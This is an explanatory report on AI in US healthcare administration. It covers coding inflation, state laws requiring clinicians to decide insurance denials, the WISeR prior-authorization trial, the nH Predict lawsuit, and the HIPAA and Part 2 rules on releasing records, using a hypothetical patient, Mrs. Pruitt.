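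These data are good evidence that coding changed, because a threefold rise in a childbirth complication in less than three years is unlikely to reflect a real change in new mothers' health. The data are much weaker evidence that the new codes are false or that AI produced them. The association links the rise to AI mainly because the tools were spreading at the same time, but hiring more CDI specialists could have the same effect. Picking the hospitals with the fastest growth also guarantees a large increase.

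An anemia code can be correct even if the mother had no transfusion, since doctors often treat mild anemia with iron or just repeat the blood test. Under the federal coding guidelines, a secondary diagnosis counts if it led to evaluation, treatment, further tests, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. The code still needs a provider's diagnosis, so software that assigns it from one low value alone violates the guidelines. If the software prompts a query instead and the doctor confirms the anemia, the code may be right. A provider-side expert cited by HFMA (2026) attributes the whole rise to more accurate documentation.

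The hospitals' own figures have a different weakness. In a fact sheet published a month before the $942 million analysis, AHA reports that the hospital case-mix index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average weight of the payment groups that hospitals billed. If a hospital codes chronic heart failure as a flare-up, its index goes up and its patients look sicker. Both sides would therefore expect the index to rise, so the increase doesn't show which side is right.

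The AHA's other explanations, the aging population and the move of simpler cases out of the hospital, depend less on the codes. They probably account for some of the overall increase, but they don't explain why anemia would triple among new mothers at one group of hospitals.

AHA also points out that insurers gain from intensive coding when they are the ones being paid. It cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, and a March 2026 settlement in which Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over False Claims Act allegations. This is a reason to distrust the insurers' motives, but the hospitals' codes could still be inflated.

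### What the charts could show

More complete coding and inflated coding look alike in claims totals, because both add diagnoses to the claim and raise the payment. Telling them apart requires checking the coded diagnoses against the patient's chart.

| Evidence | Suggests more complete coding | Suggests inflated coding |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the condition | A clinician described it before any prompt | It first appears in the answer to a prompt |
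| Test results | Several abnormal values, or a clear fall from the patient's usual level | One borderline value |
| Care | Someone monitored, investigated or treated it | Nobody acted on it |
| Charts from before the software | The same condition was there, without a code | The condition was rare there too |
| The software's corrections | It removes unsupported diagnoses as well as adding new ones | It almost only adds |

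None of these is decisive alone. A prompt can remind a doctor of a condition they had overlooked, and a real condition may need no treatment. The older charts are probably the most informative. Suppose reviewers take 1,000 maternity charts from 2022, when hospitals coded 40 of them for anemia, and apply one clinical definition to all of them without knowing which had the code. If they find about 120 women who met the definition, hospitals were missing two thirds of cases and today's coding rate of 12% is about right. If they find 45, most of the newer codes are hard to defend. Neither claims data nor a case-mix index can supply this comparison. Hospitals hold the charts and insurers can request many of them, so either could run the review.

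Insurers have a quicker test, which is to look for cases where the hospital billed a diagnosis but the medical record doesn't show the usual treatment. *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs*, from BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, calls this "discordant treatment." BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's spending on a blood disorder in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, while use of the expected treatments stayed fairly flat.

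Mrs. Pruitt's claim could easily pass the test, because her medication record shows a diuretic every day. A reviewer would have to notice that she was already taking the same dose at home.

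## Insurance denials and the laws that require a clinician to decide

Mrs. Pruitt's plan paid for her hospital stay without asking for the chart, but plans often review care more closely before it happens. Suppose that a month after she goes home, her cardiologist wants to send her to cardiac rehabilitation, a program of supervised exercise. Her plan requires prior authorization, so it has to decide before she starts whether the program is medically necessary. This roughly means that the program suits her condition, meets accepted standards of care and fits the coverage rules.

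Medicare covers cardiac rehabilitation for chronic heart failure only if the patient is stable, which excludes anyone who has had a major hospitalization for heart trouble in the past six weeks. Mrs. Pruitt was hospitalized for pneumonia, but her discharge summary includes the phrase "acute on chronic systolic heart failure." Software could therefore classify her stay as a heart hospitalization and recommend a denial.

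That denial would be an adverse determination, and so would a decision to cover only some of the sessions. US law requires human review of adverse determinations more clearly than it does for notes, queries or codes. In many states, an insurer that lets software deny care as medically unnecessary breaks the law even if the denial is correct.

Some of these laws are older than today's AI tools. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) lists Arkansas (2017), Kentucky (2019) and Michigan (2022) among the states whose laws require a clinician to make the denial but don't mention AI. Newer laws do mention it, and seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

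### Five state laws compared

The wording of each law determines the minimum review an insurer must carry out. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635*, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*.

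| State | Key words | Who has to decide | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care | A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional | January 1, 2025 |
| Arizona | "Independent medical judgment" | The insurer's medical director | July 1, 2026 |
| Iowa | AI not "the sole basis" | A clinician in the same or a similar specialty, from 2027 | July 1, 2026 |
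| Washington | AI not "the sole means" | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | June 11, 2026 |
| Illinois (lowered billing codes) | "Made or reviewed by a natural person" | Any person | January 1, 2028 |

California's wording is the strictest. Software may not deny, delay or modify care based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes the law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denial, but the word "sole" doesn't appear in the ban. A clinician must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, so a doctor who approves a denial without opening the file doesn't meet the requirement. The law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool," so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing, as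 Cigna does about PxDx, that its system isn't AI.

Arizona's law, which does not mention AI, requires the medical director to "individually review" each denial and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, whether it comes from a nurse or a program. The Arizona Legislature's earlier House version would have banned AI denials outright. Arizona already required the director to sign every prior authorization denial, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, a summary of the bill. The new law adds the individual review and also applies it to claims that the insurer denies after treatment.

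"Sole basis" is a weaker test, because an insurer can meet it by adding almost any second reason. Washington compensates by also allowing only licensed clinicians to issue denials, and they must consider the same three things as in California. Iowa has a similar requirement, but it applies only to requests made on or after January 1, 2027. Until then, an Iowa insurer could argue that a nurse who glanced at the software's answer supplied a second basis. From that date, Iowa reviewers must also attest to their specialty and training, but not that they read the patient's records.

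An Illinois act regulates downcoding, the lowering of a billing code. The bill originally required a licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Illinois bill takes aim at AI-driven downcoding*. The final act requires only a person who follows the national coding guidelines and considers the information on the claim. If the doctor disputes the result, a different person with experience of providing that service must review the records. The act covers service codes, so it might not stop an insurer from changing a diagnosis code such as Mrs. Pruitt's I50.23.

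Indiana regulates the use of AI by both insurers and providers. Since July 1, 2026, insurers may not downcode a claim based on AI alone unless a health care professional has reviewed the medical record. Providers may not use AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional has reviewed them, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). An Indiana hospital that used autonomous coding with no human review would probably break that law even if every code were correct.

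### Who is exempt

The largest gap is in plans where the employer pays workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally prevents states from regulating these self-insured plans as insurance, and most Americans with coverage through a job are in one. The Illinois act expressly exempts them. Federal rules require such a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgment, but not when it first denies the care. Two Seattle residents with the same insurer's name on their cards can therefore have different rights.

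Other exemptions vary by state. Washington's law doesn't yet cover Medicaid managed care, the private plans that serve many low-income patients, although the legislature said it wants to include them "as soon as feasible." California's law covers the state's Medicaid plans only where the state gets any federal approval it needs. Iowa's reviewer rule excludes dental, vision, long-term care and Medicare supplement policies, among others.

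Regulators do most of the work of enforcing these laws. In California, a regulator can impose penalties, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. If a company repeatedly breaks the rules in Iowa, the insurance commissioner can suspend its authority to review requests.

### Medicare Advantage and WISeR

State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans such as Mrs. Pruitt's, RISE Health notes, but federal rules in force since January 2024 impose a similar duty. The plan may use AI, but it must base medical necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual," and a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise must review a denial. If that reviewer opened Mrs. Pruitt's chart, the chest X-ray and the unchanged diuretic would be good reason to doubt that a heart problem had caused her hospital stay. In April 2025, CMS issued a final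 rule without the further limits on AI it had proposed, the Kansas Legislative Research Department reports.

Traditional Medicare, the government-run program, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial of wider use of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. A human clinician must review every denial, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026).

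Figures from Texas suggest that physician review matters. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, and that the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first. It isn't clear whether software alone did the initial review, or whether doctors' offices sent more evidence before the physicians' review. The figures also cover only one state over a short period.

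The companies have a financial reason to deny requests, because they receive a percentage of the money that Medicare saves. GAO found that the calculation is based on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this won't encourage denials because it monitors the companies and can cut their payments or remove them from the program. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but that penalty is weak if few patients appeal. If patients challenged 12% of the wrong denials and won every time, the company would still be paid for the other 88%.

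The early problems were mostly administrative. Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its pattern of denials raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

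A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the letters public. Cohen (2026), writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the first batch of records shows widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take place within about two weeks. These findings don't show how many patients went without care they needed.

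In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The Senate then voted down a repeal along party lines (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A temporary spending law that left WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to use the next spending bill to end the program.

### A doctor who nearly always agrees

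If an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials and the reviewing doctor accepts 990, her 99% agreement rate doesn't show whether she broke any of these laws. She may have caught every error if the software was wrong in 10 cases, but she missed at least 90 errors if it was wrong in 100.

In Iowa, the insurer would argue that the reviewer's reading of each file was a second basis for the denial. In Arizona, it would argue that a reviewer using independent judgment can reach the same answer as the software. Both arguments are sound if she read the files and was free to disagree. California's and Washington's rules are easier to enforce because they list what the reviewer has to consider. A regulator could request the computer logs to see whether she opened the patient's history.

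An insurer can also test directly whether the clinician's judgment is independent of the software. It could hide the software's recommendation until she has recorded a provisional decision, or mix in some files for care that independent doctors have already agreed is necessary. The five laws require neither and set no minimum time for a review.

### Software that only sorts the queue

Using software to put urgent requests first is probably lawful as long as every request gets an answer within the legal deadline. For ordinary requests, the deadline is five business days in California and three calendar days for electronic requests in Washington. Sorting doesn't decide any request, but it does make the less urgent ones wait longer, and both states restrict AI's power to "delay" care. The California statute, however, uses "delay" alongside "approve" and "deny," as a kind of decision on a request.

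When an urgent request depends on medical necessity, Iowa explicitly prohibits using AI as the sole basis for moving it to the ordinary queue, which counts as a "downgrade."

How the software sorts the queue can also influence the reviewer. If it collects the weakest requests in a folder marked "likely denial," the doctor knows the expected answer before she opens a file, which makes automation bias more likely.

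### Why the laws leave approvals alone

An insurer can usually let software approve care on its own. Washington's law expressly allows this, and another Illinois law lets an "accredited automated process" certify that care is necessary, according to Holland & Knight. California's law is less clear because it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include an approval. But its ban on AI decisions covers only denying, delaying or modifying care, so automatic approval is probably lawful there too.

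Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's bill, argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). A better reason is that a clinician has usually already recommended the care. A denial, unlike an approval, overrides that judgment, so the person who makes it should be at least as able to judge the case. Insurers also have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals but much less reason to look for wrong denials.

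Wrong approvals still do harm. An unnecessary spinal injection puts the patient at risk, and everyone who pays premiums or taxes shares the cost. The *WISeR Model RFA*, CMS's invitation for companies to apply, estimates that 25% of health spending is waste. An insurer can deal with much of this harm by checking a sample of approvals and having clinicians review requests for risky procedures, but it can't give a patient back the weeks she lost to a wrong denial. Requiring a clinician to decide denials but not approvals is therefore justified, provided that somebody monitors the approvals.

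Automated approval is harder to defend when the software approves only part of a request. Suppose Mrs. Pruitt's cardiologist asks for 36 sessions and the software approves 12. This modifies the care her doctor requested, which the California and Washington laws don't allow AI to do alone, even if the insurer calls it an approval.

A program that can only approve requests still influences denials. If it approves 90 requests out of 100, the doctor who reviews the other 10 knows that each of them failed the program's test. If the insurer makes that test stricter, more patients have to wait for a person to review their requests and risk a denial.

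### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known case about AI and Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that the program compares each patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital.

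Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to override the judgment of patients' doctors, and that it knew the program had a 90% error rate.

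By the plaintiffs' own account, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the program was wrong. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But with so few appeals, the appeals process could have corrected very few of the errors.

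UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the suit began, the company said that the tool was a guide to the care a patient may need, and that UnitedHealth decides coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Its subsidiary Optum has also said that the tool isn't generative AI, the kind that writes text, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues). Whether the tool is generative doesn't matter here, as it didn't with PxDx.

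Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. That would weaken the defense that clinicians were free to depart from the program's estimate. If the report is right, a clinician could have read every record carefully and still not have exercised independent judgment.

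In February 2025 the court dismissed part of the case but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Like the Cigna case, these two claims depend on what the plan promised. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process, because the delay could have caused many patients irreparable harm.

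The latest major ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March 9 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), requires UnitedHealth to hand over its documents analyzing nH Predict, along with the performance reviews and pay records of the care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether anyone was punished for disagreeing with the program.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can be a class action was due in September 2026 under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add the filed-rate doctrine as a new defense, as the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. The doctrine generally bars lawsuits that challenge prices a company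 has filed with a regulator, and it matters here because the plaintiffs say members overpaid for their plans.

### The insurers' case, and whether the laws have worked

The best argument for AI review is speed. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. At five minutes each, 50 million decisions would take more than 4 million hours, the work of roughly 2,000 people for a year. If software could clear the requests that insurers approve anyway, about 800 people could spend half an hour on each of the remaining 3.2 million in a year. Patients with straightforward requests would get an answer at once, and the others would get a more careful review.

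The other advantage is consistency. Two doctors may decide the same request differently, perhaps because one is tired or doesn't know the latest policy. Software can apply the same criteria to every patient, and an auditor can rerun it on old cases to look for unfair patterns. But it also repeats its mistakes. A program that misreads "acute on chronic" could recommend denying rehabilitation to every patient whose chart contains that phrase.

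Both arguments support using AI to approve requests and prepare files more than letting it deny care. Insurers seem to use it that way. In the National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey, 68% of companies selling individual major medical coverage said they used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Companies may be reluctant to admit using AI for denials, but the gap is wide.

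It is unclear whether the new laws have changed how often insurers deny care or patients appeal. Silverboard and colleagues, RISE Health and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describe what the laws require, but give no figures on denials or appeals since the laws took effect. The Arizona, Iowa and Washington laws have been in force for only about half a year. California's has been in force longer, but it is unlikely to have had a large effect because the state already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care.

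New reporting duties should produce better data. Since June 2026, Maryland insurers have had to report their adverse decisions every quarter, including whether they used AI. Washington insurers will have to report the percentage of their denials that AI aided. That percentage will depend on what counts as aid. If two similar insurers use software to sort every request, one that counts sorting as aid could report 100%, while one that counts only recommendations to deny could report almost 0%.

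### When AI writes the request or the appeal

The main argument for automatic approval is that a clinician has already judged the care necessary. This argument is weaker when hospitals use AI to write authorization requests. If one program writes the request and another approves it, the clinician's order may be the only part of the process that a person considered.

Suppose the hospital's software drafts this request for Mrs. Pruitt:

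> Mrs. Pruitt, 72, was recently hospitalized for acute on chronic systolic heart failure. She has tried exercising at home without success. In a 2023 trial, rehabilitation halved readmissions in patients like her. We request 36 sessions.

The draft seems to make a strong case, but its first sentence could get the request denied. Staff should check each statement against a source other than the draft or an AI summary.

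| In the draft | Check it against | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Hospitalized for acute on chronic systolic heart failure" | X-ray, weights and drug records from the stay | She had pneumonia, and her heart failure was stable |
| "Tried exercising at home" | A clinician's note, or Mrs. Pruitt herself | Nobody recorded this, and it may be a fabrication |
| "A 2023 trial" | The published paper | It may not exist, or may have studied different patients |
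| "36 sessions" | The cardiologist's order | The order may give another number |
| No measure of how well her heart pumps | The plan's coverage criteria | Medicare requires an ejection fraction of 35% or less |

A records specialist can check most of these, but the cardiologist should confirm the medical argument. Few laws require anyone to do so. Indiana's rule covers claims but probably not requests or appeals. But a knowingly false statement that leads Medicare to pay can create liability under the False Claims Act. The hospital also has a duty to Mrs. Pruitt to make these checks, because she would miss the program if the request failed.

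AI could make appeals much more common. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed only about 12% of denials in 2023, and won more than 80% of those appeals. AI drafting would probably help many patients whose doctors never had time to write an appeal. The success rate might fall as more weak cases were appealed, and a hospital that sent out appeals without reading them would add to human reviewers' workload.

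An appeal also has to answer the reason in the denial letter. If the plan denied rehabilitation because Mrs. Pruitt wasn't stable, her cardiologist needs to show that she was in the hospital for pneumonia and attach her weight and drug records. A well-written argument for the benefits of exercise won't help her. The hospital should also ask the doctors who signed the admission note and discharge summary to correct them, or the plan's software may find the same phrase the next time she needs care.

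## Releasing records and sending AI-written messages to patients

Until somebody corrects Mrs. Pruitt's chart, every copy will show the flare-up she never had, including the complete record requested by the lawyer handling the car accident claim. Before sending that record, the records staff have to make the six decisions in the table. Software can help with all six. Federal law reserves only one for a licensed professional, the decision to refuse access because the record could put someone in danger.

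| Decision | What AI can do | What an error looks like | Does federal law require a human reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Reads the request and fills in the intake form | The file goes to someone posing as a lawyer | No, but the hospital must verify identity |
| By what authority? | Compares the request with the signed form | Staff accept an expired form or reject a valid one | No |
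| Which patient? | Looks for pages that belong to somebody else | Another patient's lab results are in the file | No |
| Which pages? | Collects documents from several systems | The whole chart goes out when the form covers one visit | No, though unusual requests need individual review |
| What must stay back? | Flags sensitive content | The alcohol treatment note goes out | Only for a refusal based on danger |
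| By when? | Puts urgent requests first | A valid request waits past the deadline | No |

*AI in HIM* (Chakravarti, 2025) describes most of the uses in the second column. Chakravarti is chief technology and product officer of Verisma, which sells record-release software, so the column shows what a vendor offers rather than what most hospitals do.

### Checking the lawyer's letter

HIPAA requires a hospital to verify the identity and authority of any requester it doesn't already know. The privacy rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) don't prescribe one method, so staff might check a law firm's request by calling the firm at its published number. A program that only extracts the name, date of birth and pages requested won't detect a forged letter.

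If the lawyer represents Mrs. Pruitt, Mrs. Pruitt can sign an authorization. It has to describe the information, say who may release it and who may receive it, state the purpose and an expiration date or event, and be signed and dated. Software can easily check that these parts are there, but checking that the form matches the letter is harder. If the letter asks for the complete record but the form covers only treatment after the accident, the form controls, and the records of the pneumonia stay should not go out.

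After a car crash, the other driver's lawyer probably won't have the patient's signed authorization to release her records. The lawyer might send a subpoena instead, and the hospital would then usually need assurance that she has been notified or that a protective order limits how the records can be used. Software that labels both this lawyer's letter and one from her own lawyer "attorney request" would hide the most important difference between them, which is whether she authorized the release.

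Under HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to send no more of a patient's record than the purpose requires. The rule applies when an insurer asks for records to check a claim, but not when the patient requests her own record, another clinician needs it to treat her, or she has authorized the release. A hospital can handle routine requests with a standard protocol, but it must review other requests individually against its own criteria. The rule doesn't explicitly require a person to do this review. Its drafters probably assumed one would, but a hospital could argue that software satisfies the wording.

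Many releases never go through the records office. ICD10monitor's *Revenue Cycle Release of Information Presents Challenges and Opportunities* describes registration, billing and nursing staff sending records to insurers and other facilities, often without logging them. Some hospitals let insurers' employees open their members' charts directly. If a hospital promises human review of "all releases" but only its records staff check them, a large share may go unreviewed.

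Staff also have to catch pages that belong to another patient. Software can find pages with the wrong name by comparing the identifiers on every page, and will probably do so more reliably than a tired person. Another patient's information is much harder to find when it appears under the right patient's name. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* warns that an AI scribe can attribute information to the wrong patient, and that putting it in the wrong chart or disclosing it to the wrong person could be a reportable breach. Records staff can't see this error because the header is correct. The doctor who signs the note has the best chance of catching it.

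### The alcohol treatment note

The confidentiality rules known as Part 2 (42 CFR Part 2) may cover the alcohol treatment note in Mrs. Pruitt's file. They protect the records of federally assisted treatment programs more strictly than HIPAA protects other records, so that people don't avoid treatment for fear of who will find out.

The protection depends on where a record came from as well as what it says, so a reviewer has to find out who wrote each page. If Mrs. Pruitt told her hospital doctor about her drinking, the doctor's note is an ordinary medical record, but the program's account of the same facts falls under Part 2. Software that searches for "alcohol" would flag both, along with any mention of an alcohol swab, and could miss a program note that mentions only naltrexone, a drug used to treat alcohol dependence.

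HHS, the federal health department, revised Part 2 in 2024 and gave organizations until February 16, 2026 to comply. The revision brought the rules closer to HIPAA, according to HIPAA Journal. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and a hospital that receives records under that consent can generally pass them on as HIPAA allows. But nobody may use the records against her in a civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding without a court order or her separate consent. HIPAA's penalties now apply too. Some of the changes apply even to hospitals that run no treatment program, since many of them receive such records from others, according to Mondaq. These hospitals had to update their privacy notices by the February 2026 deadline, according to Pressly and Leeds (2026) in *Mark Your Calendar*.

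Mrs. Pruitt's note is old, so it may have arrived under a consent that did not allow the hospital to pass it on. An authorization for her "complete record" is also a doubtful basis for sending it to a lawyer for use in a lawsuit. The safest course is to ask her for a separate consent that names the alcohol treatment records and the claim.

The hospital can't set the request aside while it waits. Federal information-blocking rules restrict practices that are likely to interfere with lawful access to electronic health information. They make an exception for records that need a consent the hospital doesn't have, under conditions set out in the eCFR's *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests*. If the hospital has received a consent that falls short, it must make reasonable efforts to give the patient a form that meets the requirements, and it may not improperly encourage her to withhold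 consent. The refusal must also be tailored to the missing consent, so the hospital can't withhold 300 ordinary pages because of one protected note. If the hospital can't separate them, it can rely on another exception, but it must explain this in writing within ten business days.

An automatic cover letter can itself reveal that a patient has had treatment for substance use. If it says "two pages withheld under 42 CFR Part 2," a lawyer who requested the records can infer the treatment, because Part 2 covers substance use treatment records. Part 2 prohibits revealing this in the response, so the letter should say only that some material may need further authorization. Someone should read the template before the software sends any letters.

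### Refusing access because of danger

Mrs. Pruitt can also ask for the record herself. HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy most of their own information, and hospitals can refuse only for listed reasons. Some reasons require no clinical judgment. For example, a clerk, and perhaps software, can apply the exclusion for material the hospital compiled for a lawsuit.

Under section 164.524(a)(3), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a patient can be refused access to records because of danger only if a licensed health care professional has determined, "in the exercise of professional judgment," that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or another person. The patient can have the refusal reviewed. HHS explains that the reviewer must be another licensed professional who took no part in the first decision.

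*FAQ Topics*, from the federal health IT office (ONC, known for a time as ASTP), confirms that the information-blocking exception for preventing harm, section 171.201, uses HIPAA's standards of harm. But the exception and HIPAA differ on who decides whether those standards are met.

| | HIPAA, 164.524(a)(3) | Information blocking, 171.201 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must judge the danger | A licensed professional | A licensed professional who treats or has treated the patient |
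| When no clinician is needed | Never | If the hospital knows or reasonably suspects that the data are mismatched, corrupt or otherwise wrong |
| Patient asks for her own information | Danger to life or physical safety | Same |
| Her representative asks, and a clinician fears harm | Substantial harm to her or another person | Same |
| Review of the refusal | By a second licensed professional | Whatever review HIPAA or another law gives her |

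A program that predicts which patients may harm themselves after reading a psychiatric note could not lawfully withhold the note on its own. It could alert the psychiatrist, who would then have to decide whether to withhold that note from that patient. The psychiatrist could not just approve a list of fifty names, because the information-blocking test requires the determination to be "on an individualized basis," and a clinician probably could not exercise professional judgment under HIPAA without looking at the case. The second reviewer also needs reasons that can be examined, and a risk score such as 0.83 does not provide them.

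HHS expects clinicians to refuse patients access to their records on grounds of danger only "in extremely rare circumstances." It says that the mere possibility of harm isn't enough, nor is the worry that a patient will be upset. If software led a hospital to refuse access on these grounds every week, the hospital should suspect that the software was making mistakes.

The error in Mrs. Pruitt's discharge summary doesn't entitle the hospital to keep the record from her. The exception for wrong data requires a risk to someone's life or physical safety, and it only protects the hospital from a finding of information blocking. HIPAA has no matching ground for refusal. The hospital can correct the error or add a note before sending her the copy.

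The information-blocking test did not change in 2026. The health IT office had proposed tightening some information-blocking exceptions, including those for requests that a hospital calls infeasible. According to the law firm McDermott, these changes would have left hospitals with fewer grounds for refusing requests. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in October and amends other parts of the regulations. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule delays the decisions on information blocking.

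The law thus lets software approve a patient's request for her own record but lets only a clinician deny it on clinical grounds, much as it does with insurance coverage. That makes sense when the patient is asking, because a wrong refusal keeps her own information from her, while a wrong release to her usually does little harm. It makes less sense when outsiders ask, because the worst mistake is then to release a record wrongly. Nobody can undo that release, and federal law doesn't make any particular person responsible for preventing it.

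### Review that takes too long

HIPAA currently gives a hospital 30 days to act on a patient's request for their own record, plus one 30-day extension. A new rule cuts the first period to 15 calendar days and keeps the extension, so the longest lawful wait falls from 60 days to 45. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as January 19, 2027. Hospitals then have another 180 days to comply, until mid-July, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The shorter deadline leaves hospitals less time to review each request, and HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule* adds that the rule also limits the identity checks they can demand.

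A page-by-page check can use up that time quickly. At five seconds a page, a 600-page chart takes 50 minutes. A hospital that receives 40 such requests a day would need more than 33 hours of reading a day, or about four employees reading full time. If it had only three, its backlog would grow until it missed its deadlines.

A review that delays the release of records can be unlawful even if it takes only a day. Doctors have often wanted to see test results before their patients do, so that patients don't learn they have cancer from a web page. The American College of Physicians' *Exceptions to the Information-Blocking Rule* says that blanket delays of routine results for this purpose don't qualify under the harm exception. A doctor can withhold a result from a particular patient who would be endangered by seeing it, but a hospital can't set its software to hold every result until a doctor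 has looked at it.

The penalties depend on who causes the delay. D3rx's *Information Blocking Rule Overview (45 CFR Part 171)*, a vendor's summary, puts the maximum for software developers and data networks at $1 million per violation, while hospitals and doctors face lower payments from federal programs. HHS has also reached dozens of HIPAA settlements with providers who gave patients their records late or not at all.

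HIPAA sets no such deadline for the lawyer's request, because an authorization permits the hospital to send the record but doesn't require it to. State law or the information-blocking rules may still require it. Mrs. Pruitt could avoid much of the trouble by requesting the record herself and giving the lawyer what she chooses. HIPAA's deadline applies to her own request, and Part 2 lets patients see their own treatment records without a consent form.

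### A parent in Texas

The conflict between speed and judgment is much greater in Texas. Section 183.006 of Senate Bill 1188, the act that also contains the rule on reviewing AI records, requires providers to make sure that their record systems let parents of patients aged 17 or younger "immediately" obtain "complete and unrestricted access" to the child's record, unless state or federal law or a court order restricts access. The duty applies to records that providers have prepared since September 1, 2025.

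Suppose a 15-year-old tells her doctor that her father hits her. The AI scribe includes this in the draft note, the doctor signs it, and the father can see her record through the patient portal. Under HIPAA, a licensed professional may refuse a parent access that is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm to the child. But the professional has to make that decision, and the father may be able to read the note a minute after the doctor signs it.

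Such a refusal also may not fit the Texas exception. The father could argue that HIPAA allows the doctor to refuse but doesn't require it, so federal law doesn't restrict his access. The doctor could answer that the federal rule provides for this decision, and that access is restricted under it once she refuses. The doctor's reading seems better, because the father's would let a suspected abuser read the child's account of the abuse. But the text doesn't settle the point, and a hospital lawyer worried about the act's penalties might advise the doctor to give him access.

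The case is clearer under Part 2. Texas lets minors consent to some addiction treatment, and when a minor has that right, Part 2 requires the minor's written consent before the program tells a parent. Because federal law restricts the disclosure, the parent has no immediate right to the note.

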